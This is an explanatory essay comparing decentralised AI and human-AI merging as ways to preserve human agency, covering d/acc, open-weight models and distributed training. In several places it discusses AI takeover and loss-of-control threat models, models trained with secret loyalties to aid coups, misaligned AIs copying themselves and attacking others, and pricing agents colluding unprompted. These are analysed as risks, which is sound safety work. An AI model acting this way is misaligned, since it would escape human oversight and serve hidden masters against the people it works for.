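# Decentralised AI and merging humans with AI: can they preserve human agency, and how could they fail?

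## What do decentralised AI and merging with AI mean?

Decentralised AI and merging with AI are two proposals for keeping people in charge of a world with very capable AI. Decentralisation spreads the building, owning, running or directing of AI over many independent parties, so that no single party controls all of it. Merging couples a person and an AI so closely that they act as one system and the person shares the AI's abilities. Supporters of both want to protect human agency, meaning people's ability to set goals, make choices that shape outcomes, and change course later. Either proposal could be carried out without the other. For example, everyone could be connected to a single AI, or thousands of rival AIs could exist without anyone having an implant. Several people have nonetheless argued for both.

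### Four things to spread out

AI companies speak more often of "democratising" AI than of decentralising it, and they mean several things by the word. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) sorted these meanings into four goals: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and a wider say in its governance. Who holds power is easier to see if we follow a single AI model from development to use.

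Someone first has to train the model, which means running an enormous computation over data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until they produce useful behaviour. Many people can contribute to this work. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year developing the language model BLOOM, with French government funding and coordination by the AI startup Hugging Face, although the computation ran on a single French supercomputer.

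Holding the weights is a separate matter, because a finished model is a file and anyone with a copy has the model. Developers can publish the file (making it an open-weight model), keep it secret, or let customers send questions to the model over the internet without receiving the file. Weights can also spread against the developer's wishes. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it had approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues note that the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network a week later.

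Running a model takes chips and electricity. The image generator Stable Diffusion runs on a home computer's graphics card, but the largest models need a data centre, so a person who owns a copy of one may still have to rent machines from a cloud company.

That leaves the decisions about which goals the AI serves, what it refuses and who may use it. These decisions can be spread by letting each owner direct their own AI, or by having many people decide together about a shared one. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) reserves the word "democratic" for collective decisions in which the participants have a kind of equality, and separates this from making AI open and accessible. A single AI governed by a world vote would therefore be democratic even though it is centralised. Giving a thousand billionaires an AI each would decentralise AI without making it democratic.

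One of these layers is often decentralised while others are not. A popular chatbot gives many people access to AI, but one company trains it, holds the weights and sets the rules. The layers can also conflict, as when the public votes to restrict access to a risky system. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery, which few people need to operate and which a malicious user could use to find new toxins. A designated user could run it and everyone could still have the medicines. They conclude that wider access is not good in itself and that democratic governance should settle the trade-offs. This is awkward for decentralisers, because a body strong enough to restrict everyone's access is itself a centre of power.

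### Three degrees of merging

The loosest form of merging is constant use of an AI assistant that drafts, remembers and advises. The person and the AI communicate only by screen, keyboard or voice. Many people already do this to some extent.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads from or writes to the brain so that a person and a computer can exchange signals directly. Existing implants have mostly served people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor or produce speech. People who see BCIs as a way to merge with AI hope the devices will let brains and machines exchange information much faster than fingers and speech allow.

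Uploading, the most extreme form of merging, would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software, which its owner could then speed up, copy or connect directly to an AI. Nobody has uploaded a person, and philosophers dispute whether the result would be that person or only a copy.

The steps towards merging with AI differ in how easily someone can reverse them. Closing an app is simple, at least in principle. Removing an implant takes surgery, and an upload that destroyed the original brain would leave no brain to return to. If agency includes the ability to change course later, closer merging puts some agency at risk from the start.

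### Three dangers

A misaligned AI, meaning one that tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society, might take over. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

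A few people might take over using AI that does exactly what its owners ask. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order, and obedient AI could do those people's jobs. One expert rates control of AI by "a very few humans" as a much greater danger than AI controlling humans, in a forecast for 2040 on the website of Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in the United States.

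In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, until they can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes. This can happen without a takeover. Bengio and colleagues call the related case of over-reliance on AI passive loss of control, and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine their overseers.

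Giving everyone a copy of a powerful AI weakens a would-be oligarch, but it also increases the number of AI systems that could go wrong and the number of rivals who feel they must leave decisions to AI to keep up.

### What control is

Many writers on loss of control never define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw either, because luck is not reliable.

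Being in control has four requirements. The person, firm or country in control must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. They need enough capacity to respond to the range of situations they face, which is known in cybernetics as requisite variety. And the people and machines they rely on must work towards roughly the same goals. Humanity as a whole has occasionally managed such a loop. For example, scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

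People lose at least some control when any of the four fails, even if no AI gains it. For example, courts with human judges lose some of their ability to find the truth when they are overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company does not control how its driver steers, and does not need to, as long as the parcels arrive. If the driver steals the truck, the company loses control of it even though the driver still has it. The same point applies to AI, since a dictator with an obedient AI meets all four requirements. Saying that "humans" remain in control therefore tells us very little unless we also say which humans.

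The definition also requires less than what Bengio and colleagues mean by a person's autonomy. Their concept includes the freedom and ability to act on one's choices, but it also requires that a person's values be their own and not the product of manipulation or deception. The requirement about values matters most for merging, because an AI close enough to a person to serve their goals could also shape those goals.

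### Comfort without control

Chin and colleagues observe that a comatose patient can set no goals but does not automatically come to harm, so losing control need not be harmful. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a future in which something similar happens to everyone. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she reported that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. An employee of a large AI lab told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence arrived and thought it better than everyone dying. People in such a world would be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would still mean, and when most of humanity agreed to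 any of it.

This arrangement is usually called handover. Teslo reads the essayist Scott Alexander as favouring a strong version, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. One can defend this as a use of control, since humanity sets a last goal and gets it. People also delegate to pilots, surgeons and governments without feeling diminished. But voters can dismiss a government and patients can find another surgeon, whereas nobody could reset the goal after a complete handover. The arrangement therefore fails the first requirement for control, however well the AI treats people. Someone who cares only about welfare may accept this, but someone who values agency for its own sake would have lost it, even if the world were pleasant to live in.

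It is hard to say how many people in the field favour handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's own estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community do, and calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has rejected it. Williams doubts him, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz worries that the opponents of handover have no plan. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, the same is true of decentralisation and merging.

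### Where the two ideas came from

Merging is the older of the two ideas in computing. In 1960 the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which proposed a very close coupling between a person and a computer. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) recounts that the person would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while the computer did the routine work, and the two would think together as colleagues do. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart described something closer to a tool, a system of devices, methods and training under the control of its human user. Designers still argue over which to build. Licklider expected symbiosis to be a temporary stage that might last 10 years or 500, and conceded that machines alone would come to dominate thinking in the distant future.

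OpenAI's founders made the case for decentralisation in their December 2015 announcement, which described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, argued in interviews that if everyone had AI, no small group could hold overwhelming power, and the many AIs of well-meaning people would restrain the occasional bad one. OpenAI later kept the weights of its strongest models private. In 2016 Musk co-founded Neuralink to build brain implants, partly because he thought people needed a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. Mowshowitz quotes a November 2026 Axios report in which Musk still expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors" but also backs technology to amplify the brain. Altman's essay "The Merge" (2017) argued that people and machines had already begun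 to merge. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, drew on the ideas of both decentralisation and merging in essays of 2023 and 2025 about d/acc, his programme for speeding up defensive and decentralised technology.

Advocates of decentralised AI mainly claim that many AIs, controlled by many different people, will hold each other in check, so that no single AI or owner can overpower the rest. These checks fail if the AIs share a flaw or cooperate against the people they serve. Advocates of merging mainly claim that people joined to AI will stay relevant, either because they add something the AI lacks or because the link lets them think and act fast enough to keep steering. They could still lose that relevance if the human slows the AI down and competitors use AI alone.

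## Why might many AIs protect human agency better than one?

There are at least four arguments for decentralisation: redundancy, protection against a seizure of power, room for different values, and the use of scattered knowledge. They have different premises, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

### Redundancy

Having many AIs could provide backup if one fails, as an airliner's second engine does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. If the world relied on one AI and its alignment were subtly wrong, or conditions moved beyond anything in its training, there would be no spare, competitor or independent check. They cite the internet, immune systems and ecological networks as distributed systems that cope well with damage.

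Many AIs can protect human agency better than one only if they fail for different reasons, since ten copies of one model give no protection against a flaw in that model. A failed AI must also leave the others intact. The comparison with engines is weakest here, because a broken engine usually just stops, whereas a misaligned AI could keep running, copy itself and attack the others.

### Preventing a seizure of power

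In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe three ways AI could end rulers' dependence on people who might refuse an order. A head of government or a company boss could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone with access to the training process could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army and civil service later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

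Spreading AI capability most directly reduces the danger of sole access. It helps less against secret loyalties, because every copy of a popular open-weight model would carry any loyalty hidden in it, although outsiders could at least inspect the model. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing strong capabilities with several independent bodies, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and having AI systems refuse to help with coups. These measures are much more limited than giving everyone the weights. It might be enough for parliament, the courts and the opposition to have AI about as good as the president's.

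Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, makes a related argument from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even despots have had limited attention, so opponents could always regroup somewhere distant. AI that watches everyone removes that limit, and Buterin fears that a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could then control a whole country indefinitely. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is less sure that the means of surveillance lead so directly to its abuse. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet behaves much better. He finds the usual explanations for this unconvincing and calls it an ongoing puzzle.

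### Room for different values

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in interviews in 2024 that people would soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants. He compared the assistants to the press. A country with only one newspaper has a problem even if that newspaper is honest, so LeCun wanted many assistants, built on open models that people could adapt to their own languages, cultures and politics.

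The case for many AIs starts from the premise that no single set of values suits everyone. Trivedi and colleagues argue that every objective an AI optimises favours some values over others. The common method of training on human ratings in effect combines people's conflicting preferences through a hidden voting rule, and the result no longer shows that people disagreed. They also cite evidence that models trained this way give similar answers to one another and make people's own language more like the models'.

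Mark Zuckerberg's letter "Personal Superintelligence" (July 2025) makes a commercial version of the argument. He contrasted Meta's plan to give each person a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals with what he described as a rival plan to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and let humanity live on a dole from the output. Under Meta's plan, people would direct their own AI day to day, but Meta would still control the model and could change everyone's assistant overnight. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to make open.

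### Scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because so much of it is local and short-lived. For example, one person might know that a machine is idle, and another that a ship is sailing half empty. Prices let them act on what they know without anyone collecting it all. By the same reasoning, if many AIs each worked for a different person, they could use those people's knowledge of their own circumstances, which a central AI would lack.

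A superintelligence with sensors everywhere could collect far more information than Hayek's planner, so his argument looks weaker than it did in 1945. Trivedi and colleagues give reasons to think it survives. People change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and they form some of their preferences only by dealing with others. Open legal procedures also let people bring forward private information and contest a decision. On this view, some of the knowledge does not exist until people have argued or tried things out, so surveillance could not collect it beforehand.

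### d/acc

All four arguments assume that the many AIs can survive one another. Buterin's d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, aims to make that true. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, and Buterin chooses those that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority.

Buterin draws his main evidence from geography. *My techno-optimism* attributes the survival of Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, partly to clever politics and partly to mountains. Difficult terrain also helped the anarchist societies of Zomia, in the Asian highlands, keep their freedom, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced no such societies. Buterin explained in *d/acc* (2025) that when defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all,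 followed by rule by the strongest. These examples are suggestive at most, since North Korea is mountainous too. Buterin himself excludes feudal Europe, where castles protected the lords, because he wants defence that ordinary people can afford.

Defence and decentralisation are also linked because groups find it harder to agree on what to punish than on what to reward. Buterin saw a small example of this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds shared projects around Ethereum. When some of the biggest recipients turned out to be Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. Organisations often leave decisions about what to punish to a central board, and good defences mean fewer of these decisions are needed. Fast vaccines reduce the need to pursue people who spread a disease, and secure computers reduce the need to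 invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

Buterin applies the idea to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months because buildings filter their air, pocket testers detect the virus, and about 60% of people take basic precautions.

He explains why he wants all three parts of the programme (decentralised, defensive and accelerating) by dropping each in turn.

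Decentralised acceleration without an emphasis on defence may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears most. But if attack stays easier than defence, there is a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in charge for good. Buterin says many enthusiasts for decentralised AI take this approach and have no good answer to the risk that AIs will disempower people in general.

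When power is centralised, the central authority can itself cause harm, and Buterin gives Covid as an example. He thinks research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic. He also blames centralised authority for the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne, and expects the backlash against compulsory measures to last for decades. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but his other two points do not depend on it.

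Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. Buterin accepts that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far with nuclear non-proliferation, but does not expect it to work forever. He would still support liability rules for AI and, if those were not enough, a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, rejects this selectiveness. Under the name Beff Jezos, he is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism (e/acc), which treats faster progress as the only way forward. He and Buterin debated in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode of 25 March that a16z republished in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to a16z crypto's summary, d/acc calls for more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They discussed whether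 anyone can steer acceleration at all. The case for d/acc depends on the answer, because people can favour defensive technologies only if they can choose which technologies come first. Buterin's 2023 essay gives the example of solar panels, which became cheap after decades of deliberate effort by governments, companies and engineers.

Nielsen likes d/acc but finds gaps in it. Most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses, so they are harder to sort than they seem. Markets also undersupply safety because those who provide it capture little of its value, as happened to the makers of the Covid vaccines. Buterin does not specify how to change that. Nielsen worries most that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that anyone could make easily once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is for nobody to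 learn them, and d/acc has no method for ensuring that.

### Would many AIs stay many?

A world can have excellent defences and still end up with one dominant AI. Some writers use "polytheistic" for a future in which many superintelligent AIs keep each other in balance. Buterin finds the idea interesting but doubts that the balance would last.

His doubts come partly from running Ethereum, which is decentralised. Its computers can use several independently written programs, which keeps any one codebase from controlling the network. One of these programs, Prysm, once had a share of over 70%, which fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. Many other markets have turned into natural monopolies. If AIs improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead very quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than people, nothing could restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, because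 information businesses so often end with one or two winners.

In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that whether power stays balanced among AI developers depends on how AI capability grows. If one developer is six months behind another and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month gap makes the leader 64 times as capable (2⁶ = 64). Accelerating growth therefore destroys the balance of power that steady exponential growth would preserve, and a sudden leap could let one developer take over.

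The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects the balance to hold. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that the supply of hardware limits how fast anyone can grow, and that the leading competitors are close together. If he is right, the gap between the best developer and the next should stay small even as AI does more of the AI research, whereas Buterin's worry implies that the gap should widen.

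Even a lasting balance between AIs would not satisfy Buterin, because people could end up as pets in a world run by many AIs just as easily as in a world run by one. He therefore puts more hope in merging humans with AI.

### The case for one

If many AIs would tend towards one anyway, it may be better to choose that one carefully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, strong enough to prevent threats to its own position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. He argues that some problems cannot be solved without a singleton, because independent powers can slide into wars and arms races that none of them wanted, though he does not claim that every singleton would be good. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he also described multipolar futures in which competition between cheap, quickly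 copied digital workers drives incomes down to subsistence.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity has not drawn one so far. If a future technology let any small group kill millions, the possibility Nielsen calls recipes for ruin, even one group in a million willing to do it would be too many. Bostrom concluded that only very effective policing and global governance could stabilise such a world. He illustrated the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would stream video and sound for machines to analyse. Buterin cites the tag as an example of what people accept when they give up on decentralisation.

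Even so, few people seem to want a monopoly on AI. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer one body to have a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everyone. The proposed monopolists included companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen notes that Buterin's followers tend to already like alternatives to central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what other people want.

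A more practical version of the dispute is whether the United States and its allies should have a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of developing AGI. He thought this necessary to protect the technology from China and keep it under a proper chain of command. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for merging the Western projects. A merger would end the race among Western companies and could leave more time for safety work, but it might also provoke China to race harder. Security could improve, although a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. They tentatively opposed a merger,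 mainly because it would concentrate so much power and remove the rivals who might have checked it.

By late 2026 the dispute had shifted to what safety-minded companies should do on their own. In what Scott Alexander calls Plan C, those companies race to build a lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerous, use the time to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander still prefers a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C fails that test. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in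 Few Hands* (2026) summarises his practical objection that if several labs adopt the plan, each will begin to see the others' speed as a threat. His alternatives include spreading defensive AI widely and physically splitting a model's weights between countries, so that no single organisation can easily control the whole model.

Buterin says he has only medium confidence in these claims. His objection is strong if several groups can plausibly see themselves as the careful ones, as the leading labs already do. It is weaker against someone who believes a reckless company will otherwise build powerful AI first, because that person may prefer a flawed plan to none.

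### Can a lone AI be cooperative?

Trivedi and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, question whether the usual way of building AI could produce a good singleton. They call this approach solipsistic because it treats the rest of the world as something to predict rather than as other players who will respond. In their opening example, three rival booking systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system did what its owner asked.

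The standard mathematical model of an AI making decisions is the Markov decision process. When the AI takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the AI's overall strategy π. After release, however, people, institutions and other algorithms notice the strategy and adapt to it. The probability then depends on π too, becoming P_π(s′ | s, a), and the right model is a game with several players. The more an AI exploits patterns in its old data, the more reason others have to break those patterns. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining and expect the problem to get worse as AI becomes more capable.

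A world of adapting players can settle into many stable patterns, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society steers towards the good patterns and away from the bad ones. They want developers to test AI against opponents that adapt, design rules and institutions along with the systems, and measure how AI affects people's skills and choices.

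One of the three objections they answer, which they trace to Bostrom, is that many AIs can race, collude or deadlock, so a single well-aligned system is easier to make safe. They accept that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing, but reject the comparison between a perfect single AI and a messy crowd. They argue that the single AI would also have to operate among people, institutions and other software, which its designers would have ignored, and that societies have long experience of managing many actors, for example through regulation.

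Trivedi and colleagues also answer the objection that competition will produce cooperation without any special effort. They say this happens when the same identifiable parties meet repeatedly, can build reputations and punish cheats, and have time to learn before the damage mounts. AI systems may not meet these conditions, because they often deal anonymously and an owner can retrain one or hide behind a shell company. In experiments, AI pricing agents have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to.

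Finally, critics say that nothing terrible has happened yet. Others reply that recommendation algorithms have already increased polarisation, and that the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time a larger failure becomes undeniable.

The paper makes a good case against releasing one supposedly aligned AI into a busy world and expecting things to go well. That case is weaker against a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which could stop others from adapting in ways it disliked and would not need to cooperate with them. People under a singleton would have lost control in the sense that matters here, since nothing they did in response could change the outcome. The reply about competition also counts against supporters of decentralisation who expect many AIs to balance each other without much help.

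### Ten developers

The two sides disagree about whether good AIs could contain bad ones, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of building a disastrous AI. If one such AI is enough to ruin everyone, the chance that all ten developers avoid disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the risk is about 40%. If the good AIs can contain the bad ones as long as there is at least one good AI, disaster requires all ten developers to fail, and the risk is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With a single developer, the risk would be 5%, so having ten is far more dangerous in the first case and far safer in the second.

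Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem like the 40% case in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on the member who most underestimates the danger, so adding members makes a mistake more likely even if they all mean well.

The truth could also lie somewhere in between, with the good AIs able to contain a few bad ones but not many.

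| Disastrous AIs needed to overwhelm the rest | Risk with ten developers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 6 | about 1 in 360,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

Ten developers are therefore safer than one only if the good AIs can handle two bad ones at the same time. If instead the others stop each disastrous AI with some fixed probability, they would have to succeed about 90% of the time just to bring the total risk down to the 5% of a lone developer. The very small numbers at the bottom of the table also depend heavily on the systems failing independently, because a flaw shared by all ten would raise the risk back towards the chance of that flaw.

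How much the other AIs can help depends on the kind of disaster. If one of ten AIs helps someone release an engineered virus, the nine well-behaved ones cannot undo the release, though they may speed up a vaccine. If one tries to gather money and computers for a takeover, it needs things that the other nine and their owners already hold, and they have reason to resist. People who favour a single project tend to think of disasters like the virus, while people who favour many AIs tend to think of the attempted takeover.

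The calculation so far leaves out the danger of a person seizing power with a perfectly obedient AI. Suppose that the owners of a lone project would do this with probability s, that a seizure of power would be as bad as a disastrous AI, and that having ten developers would prevent it entirely. The lone project's total risk is then 1 − 0.95(1 − s). Even if one disastrous AI is enough to ruin everyone, having ten developers is safer once s exceeds about 37%. If it takes two disastrous AIs, the threshold falls to about 4%.

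## How widely can AI capability be spread in practice?

Comparing one developer with ten assumes that ten independent parties could each have AI of similar strength. Anyone outside the few leading companies has four ways to get it: download a finished model, run a smaller one on their own device, join others to train one over the internet, or use a market that pays strangers for computing power. So far, downloading has spread capability much further than the other three.

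### Open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score of a model's general ability. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on this score. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

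The lag in months makes open models look closer to the best closed models than they are, because it counts only the time since a closed model first reached their level. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a different index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open models would need to get from 51 to 60.

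The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months where the questions are public, but 8–10 months where they are private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the best open models 4–7 months behind in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months in October 2026. Anyone can therefore download a model about as good as the best one on sale 4–10 months earlier.

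Such a model is good enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. Catching up has also taken little computation. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scores slightly above Grok 4, a closed model xAI released six months before, and used roughly one-eightieth of the training computation. The estimate of Grok 4's training computation is speculative, but a modest error would not explain so large a difference.

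How much a lag of months matters depends on why people want many AIs. A model that is months old may be good enough for redundancy, or as an assistant with different values. It may not be enough to prevent a seizure of power, because that depends on how far the strongest AI is ahead of everyone else's. As Buterin calculated, the same six-month lead matters far more if progress is speeding up.

Open weights also leave training to a few companies, which can stop publishing the weights whenever they like. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an online service. If a company stopped publishing, people would keep the copies they had downloaded, but those copies would soon be out of date. The companies that still publish weights are also large. DeepSeek, one of the best known, plans a data centre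 with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

Some projects also open up the training. In August 2026 the Marin project began publicly training a model with 535 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and that it publicly predicted how well the model would score. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, donated the computing power. Governments can also supply computing power. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes work on a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union.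 Both projects let more people see or take part in how large models are made, but each still depends on one large donor or funder.

### Running a model at home

When a model runs on its owner's computer, no company can read the conversations, suddenly change the model or switch it off, as it could with an online service. But some models are too large for a personal computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 88 of them. Most people would have to rent machines to run it.

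Personal devices run smaller models, which improve quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any size within a year. Relying on these smaller models adds some months to the lag, but no one can withdraw the fairly recent level of ability they provide.

Volunteers can also pool their computers to run a model that none of them could run alone. In BigScience's *Petals* system, each computer holds part of the model and passes its results to the next. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it produces up to 6 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which is fast enough for a chat. At that speed, an AI agent that writes a million tokens for a job would need about 46 hours, and strangers' computers would process data derived from its owner's work.

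### How to train a model over the internet

Training usually takes place in one building because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Each chip uses some of the data to calculate how the parameters should change, and the chips combine their results before the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

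Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to communicate far less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method came from Google DeepMind. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, whose parameters are θₜ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Site i ends with parameters θₜ,ᵢ.
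3. Each site sends only the difference between where it started and where it ended, θₜ − θₜ,ᵢ.
4. The system averages the differences from all k sites: Δₜ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θₜ − θₜ,ᵢ).
5. An outer update applies the average to the shared model, which goes back to every site for the next round.

The simplest outer update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αΔₜ, where α sets the size of the change. If α is 1, the new shared model is the average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update moves partly in the direction of earlier ones.

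For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one message is 20 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second needs about 44 minutes to send it. A site that sent a message after every step would upload 10,000 gigabytes over 500 steps, which would take 15 days. With H = 500, it sends only one 20-gigabyte message in those 500 steps.

Averaging the copies can produce a good model even though they may drift apart. Douillard and colleagues tested this on small models of 60 to 400 million parameters. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With eight sites communicating every 500 steps (H = 500), the 150-million-parameter model reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation, in which the sites communicated after every step, reached 15.30. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made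 perplexity only 2.9% worse.

Later work found that computation becomes less efficient as it is spread over more sites. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single data centre for the same result. Spreading the work over a few dozen large sites is therefore much more efficient than spreading it over everyone's laptops.

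### The largest internet runs

Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, used DiLoCo to train the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Nous Research followed with a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience. Both runs accepted only approved participants, but the largest run reported by March 2026 was open to anyone. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model for Covenant AI, the company that runs the training network Templar. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants took part, about 17 of them in a typical round.

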